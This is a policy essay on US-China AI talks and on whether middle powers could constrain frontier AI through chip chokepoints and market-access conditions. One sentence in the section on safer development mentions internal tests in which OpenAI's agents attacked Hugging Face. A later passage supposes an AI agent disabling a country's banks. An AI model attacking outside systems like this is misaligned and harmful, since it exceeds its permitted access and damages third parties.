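The United States and China first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They met again shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the summit, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

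Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release. The exchange could be useful because developers in both countries need better tests, but neither side has promised to act on a bad result.

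The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced an understanding about AI in war. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech site also notes that the Americans have not explained what counts as human involvement. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or has to confirm each strike. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower agreement that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

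Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other. They have not set a limit on training, agreed on a danger threshold or inspections, or included other countries in the talks. They are also still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

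### The argument for going ahead

The case for changing the rules without the two governments rests on five premises:

1. Frontier developers need things that other states control.
2. Enough of those states would withhold them together.
3. Those states could withstand the retaliation.
4. The developers could not find substitutes in time.
5. Development would become safer, and would not just move elsewhere.

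All five premises have to be true. If each independently had a 70 percent chance, the chance that all were true would be 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 59 percent. But the premises affect one another. A larger coalition could bear retaliation more easily and would leave developers fewer alternative suppliers, so the chance that all five are true depends heavily on how many states would act together.

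States could withhold either supplies or customers, and the premises hold up differently in each case.

### The supplies that developers need

The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls one can stop the rest of the chain. The shares below are rough industry estimates for 2025.

| What chipmakers or developers need | Main suppliers | Share of world supply |
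|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands | 100% |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, Germany | 100% |
| Light-sensitive coatings for the same process | Several Japanese companies | About 90% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About 80% |

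Nvidia designs its processors in California but depends on TSMC to make them, so American developers clearly need things that other states control.

Chinese developers depend on these suppliers much less. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the export. Chinese companies make less advanced chips on older machines and can buy some of Nvidia's second-tier H200 processors under licence, though Bessent says they have ordered few. A joint cut-off would therefore do serious harm to American developers but little to Chinese ones. In the race game, this would be close to the case where only one player is penalised, and the US government could fairly object that it would help China win.

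A coalition could try to make the penalty more equal. It could also stop selling China older lithography machines, materials and memory, and stop renting it computing power. But American restrictions already cover part of this, so the coalition would have less left to threaten China with.

The United States also has some control over the same chokepoints, because its export rules cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea use many American tools. These rules let Washington block sales but not compel them, so if the Dutch government refused to license a machine for a factory in Arizona, American law could not force it to grant the license. Washington could, however, cut off the American parts ASML needs to build machines for any customer.

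### The customers that developers need

Market-access conditions are a milder form of pressure. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose them in a Project Syndicate commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept independent audits and pre-release safety tests. The governments would also share testing facilities and incident-monitoring systems, and agree on red lines for frontier AI. LaForge and Orr concede that agreement will be difficult, and would use the Geneva summit in June 2027 to prepare a common position.

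The EU and the 12 members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, together account for 30 percent of world trade and more than half of US trade, according to Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*. The CPTPP's members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain. But these figures include goods such as cars and medicines, so they are only a rough guide to how much AI developers earn in these countries.

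The size of the market also limits how much a coalition can ask for. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, $30 billion of it in the coalition's countries, and keeps 40 percent of its revenue as profit. Leaving those markets would cost it $12 billion a year. It would accept tests and audits that cost $1 billion, but it would leave rather than accept a year's halt in training that it believed would cost it $50 billion. A coalition can therefore probably use market access to get the testing and auditing that LaForge and Orr want, but not the halt in the middle-power treaty.

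### Whether enough states would act together

A few states might be enough to cut off supplies. The Netherlands could stop sales of new extreme ultraviolet lithography machines by itself, and South Korea could cause a severe memory shortage. But a state that cut off supplies would bear most of the loss, and each supplier has strong reasons to refuse. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, is one of Europe's most valuable companies. South Korea's SK Hynix earns much of its profit from AI memory. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops.

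Chipmaking countries might also prefer to use their position to gain access to frontier AI. Forethought, a research organization, describes a possible deal in which they would get this access in return for continuing to supply the United States with chips. The deal would make them richer and perhaps safer from their neighbours, but it would not limit training. A government that has promised steady supplies can hardly threaten to end them over AI safety. Brookings opposes using the chokepoints to apply pressure at all, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

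More states could join in setting market-access conditions, since none would have to give up its main export. However, few are ready to do so. Schwab and colleagues found that, in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, almost every body that evaluates AI models lacks the power to act on its results. If such a body found that a model helped users make a biological weapon, it could publish a warning but not stop sales. Governments would first have to give these bodies that power by law.

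Cooperation is also difficult inside the EU, which would be the largest member of any such coalition. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, and the EU signed only in late June 2026. A small disagreement like this could delay a joint market condition long enough for the developers or Washington to make separate offers.

### What retaliation would involve

Brookings expects Washington to react even to a middle-power project that only pools resources. Washington could attach conditions to sales of AI chips, tighten the terms on which foreigners rent computing power, use its security alliances to discourage countries from taking part, or threaten tariffs on semiconductors. It would have more reason to take these steps if a coalition tried to limit American developers.

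The United States could also cut off access to the models themselves. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control, not a punishment for an ally, but it cut off Americans as well as users abroad. A deliberate cut-off could avoid much of the disruption to Americans if companies had time to set up checks on users' nationality. Cutting off access would also weaken other countries' threats to close their markets, because Washington would already have shown that it was willing to give up those sales, whatever the companies thought.

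Earlier disputes suggest that middle powers give way quickly. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services that would have fallen mainly on American companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That autumn, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China retaliated by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended the order after seven weeks.

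But the United States has also given way to a state that controlled a chokepoint. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, Washington agreed to cut some tariffs and suspend a new export-control rule, and China postponed its controls for a year. This is the best evidence that a threat to supplies can work against the United States. But China had advantages that a coalition of American allies would lack, because it could decide alone, had a huge market of its own, and did not depend on American troops.

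### How soon developers could manage without

The speed of a cut-off depends on what the coalition withholds. If ASML stopped selling new machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and developers might not notice for years. Refusing to service the machines would work sooner, as would banning exports of coatings, memory or finished processors. Even then, developers would keep the chips they already own. If a company's computing power would otherwise double each year, then one year after a complete cut-off it would have half of what it had planned, but still as much as it has today. Frontier training would grow more slowly but continue, which might suit those who want a slower pace but not those who want a halt.

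Developers and their governments would use the time to find other suppliers. Micron, an American company, also makes high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC already has a factory in Arizona. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese companies. The chipmakers found other sources, Korean companies began to produce more of the chemicals, and the factories kept running. But Japan only slowed sales, and ASML would be harder to replace than a chemical supplier. Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine by 2025, but it had not yet produced usable chips.

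Developers will probably lack good substitutes for the most specialised equipment for several years, longer than for most of the other items. A coalition could threaten to withhold this equipment only once, because the United States would then pay almost any price to build its own supply.

A company that can sell more at home may find lost customers easier to replace. A small developer that depends on European business would suffer more than a large one with American government contracts.

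### Safer development or development elsewhere

If a coalition sets conditions for selling AI in its market, developers might change only their paperwork. In a review, Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's comparison of AI with data protection. Companies rebuilt their data systems to meet European privacy law, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers a full risk assessment, and publish much less in other countries. But the review also cites Iradukunda, who argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Maintaining a different model for each market would be expensive, so companies that signed the code would probably apply its measures worldwide.

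Whether a coalition's rule changes conduct outside its member countries can depend on what the rule requires. A requirement to publish test results may have no effect outside those countries, while a requirement to train a model not to help with cyberattacks will usually affect every copy of the model. A coalition that wants safer conduct everywhere should therefore choose requirements that change the model itself where it can.

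A sales condition has less effect on what a company does internally, such as the tests during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The coalition could require developers to prove that their internal testing is safe before they sell later models, and a developer with a valuable foreign business might accept. But a developer that expected to gain more from using its best model privately could choose not to sell it.

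American developers are unlikely to escape the rules by moving their data centres abroad, since Trump says he will not allow them to build outside the United States. The greater danger is that customers would switch to developers who ignored the rules, and that those developers would take the technical lead. Anyone can already download near-frontier Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and run them very cheaply. A government can forbid hospitals and banks to use an unapproved model, but it cannot easily stop individuals from copying one. Strict rules could therefore make a country's own citizens less safe if they drove people to models with weaker safeguards.

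### Leicht's case against pressure from outside

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that attempts to constrain American developers from abroad fail and do harm. In his view, a market-access rule is in effect a rule about development if a company must change how it builds a model to keep a vital market. He says Washington will see it that way too, and that a developer that finds the rule burdensome can ask the US government for help.

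Leicht thinks such rules worked best when few people noticed them. Officials could write technical requirements, companies would build systems to comply, and by the time politicians objected, the rules would be hard to remove. Now that governments regard AI as a matter of national power, opposition starts much earlier. He also thinks the attempt has damaged campaigners' standing in the United States, where opponents can dismiss a safety law as an import from Europe. Other countries' governments have little reason to trust a movement that asks them to use scarce bargaining power on the world's behalf.

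Leicht agrees that chipmaking countries have real leverage, but says it would be "economically suicidal" to use it. He wants safety advocates in these countries to work on defences against misuse, protection for workers and a sound national AI strategy. If that made middle powers stronger, they might one day influence AI development after all. In an interview with Tom Reed, he preferred a supply chain shared by the whole American alliance, with each country doing what it does best.

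Trump's UN speech and Canada's retreat fit Leicht's prediction that Washington will resist foreign rules. Leicht's claim that outside pressure harms safety efforts inside the United States has less support. California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025, after the EU had adopted its AI Act, so the EU's law did not prevent states from passing their own. It might have made a federal law harder to pass, but nobody can know what Congress would have done without it.

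Leicht was also writing in early 2026, before the summer's incidents. Since then, governments from every inhabited continent have signed the Call for Control, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call. A demand for tests that leading developers have already accepted should provoke less resistance than an unexpected one. His objection is much stronger against a forced halt. Neither company has accepted one, and middle powers could impose it only by using the leverage he calls suicidal.

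### If Washington and Beijing write the rules

The joint guardrails that Trump announced raise the opposite possibility, that the United States and China will agree on rules and expect everyone else to follow. The two countries have what Gruber called go-it-alone power, because they can gain from restraining each other whether or not other countries join. Both also control models and markets that other countries need.

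The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in August 1967, when they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries could not stop the treaty, but the superpowers needed their signatures. These countries used that leverage to obtain a binding duty to negotiate disarmament, which the first drafts had mentioned only in the preamble, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The duty to negotiate has since proved much weaker than they had hoped.

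If the United States and China limited frontier training, the rest of the world would gain most of the safety benefit without having to enforce the limits or face retaliation. Middle powers could also set their own conditions more easily, because American developers could no longer object that tests would give China the lead.

What other countries might lose from a US–Chinese agreement depends on its terms. President Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and large language models. An agreement to keep other countries from getting large numbers of chips would rule that out and leave them dependent on two suppliers. The United States and China might also agree on a low standard and then press others not to exceed it. Trump's talk of moderate regulations and his government's request to the G20 make a low standard at least as likely as a strict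 one. Guardrails about war would address the superpowers' fear of each other, but they would not help a small country if an AI agent disabled its banks.

Chatham House calls alignment with one superpower a bet that it will remain willing and able to provide access, and advises governments that make this bet to get written guarantees. Forethought describes a far more drastic guarantee, in which American data centres would contain "kill switches" that let allies destroy the centres if the United States cut off access to its AI. It concedes that this is well outside what governments would now consider. Few governments would accept such a threat on their own territory, and the United States would have the least reason to accept one once it was far ahead.

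Chipmaking countries would have a better chance of influencing the terms of an agreement between the United States and China than of forcing them to make one. Any joint limit on AI training would need controls on new chips, and the most reliable place to start tracking chips is the factory. Washington and Beijing would need Taiwan and South Korea to keep records and refuse sales to unapproved buyers, and the Netherlands to do the same for chipmaking machines. In return, these governments could ask for access to approved models, places among the inspectors or a vote on later changes. They would risk much less retaliation by helping with an agreement the two powers already wanted than by trying to impose one.
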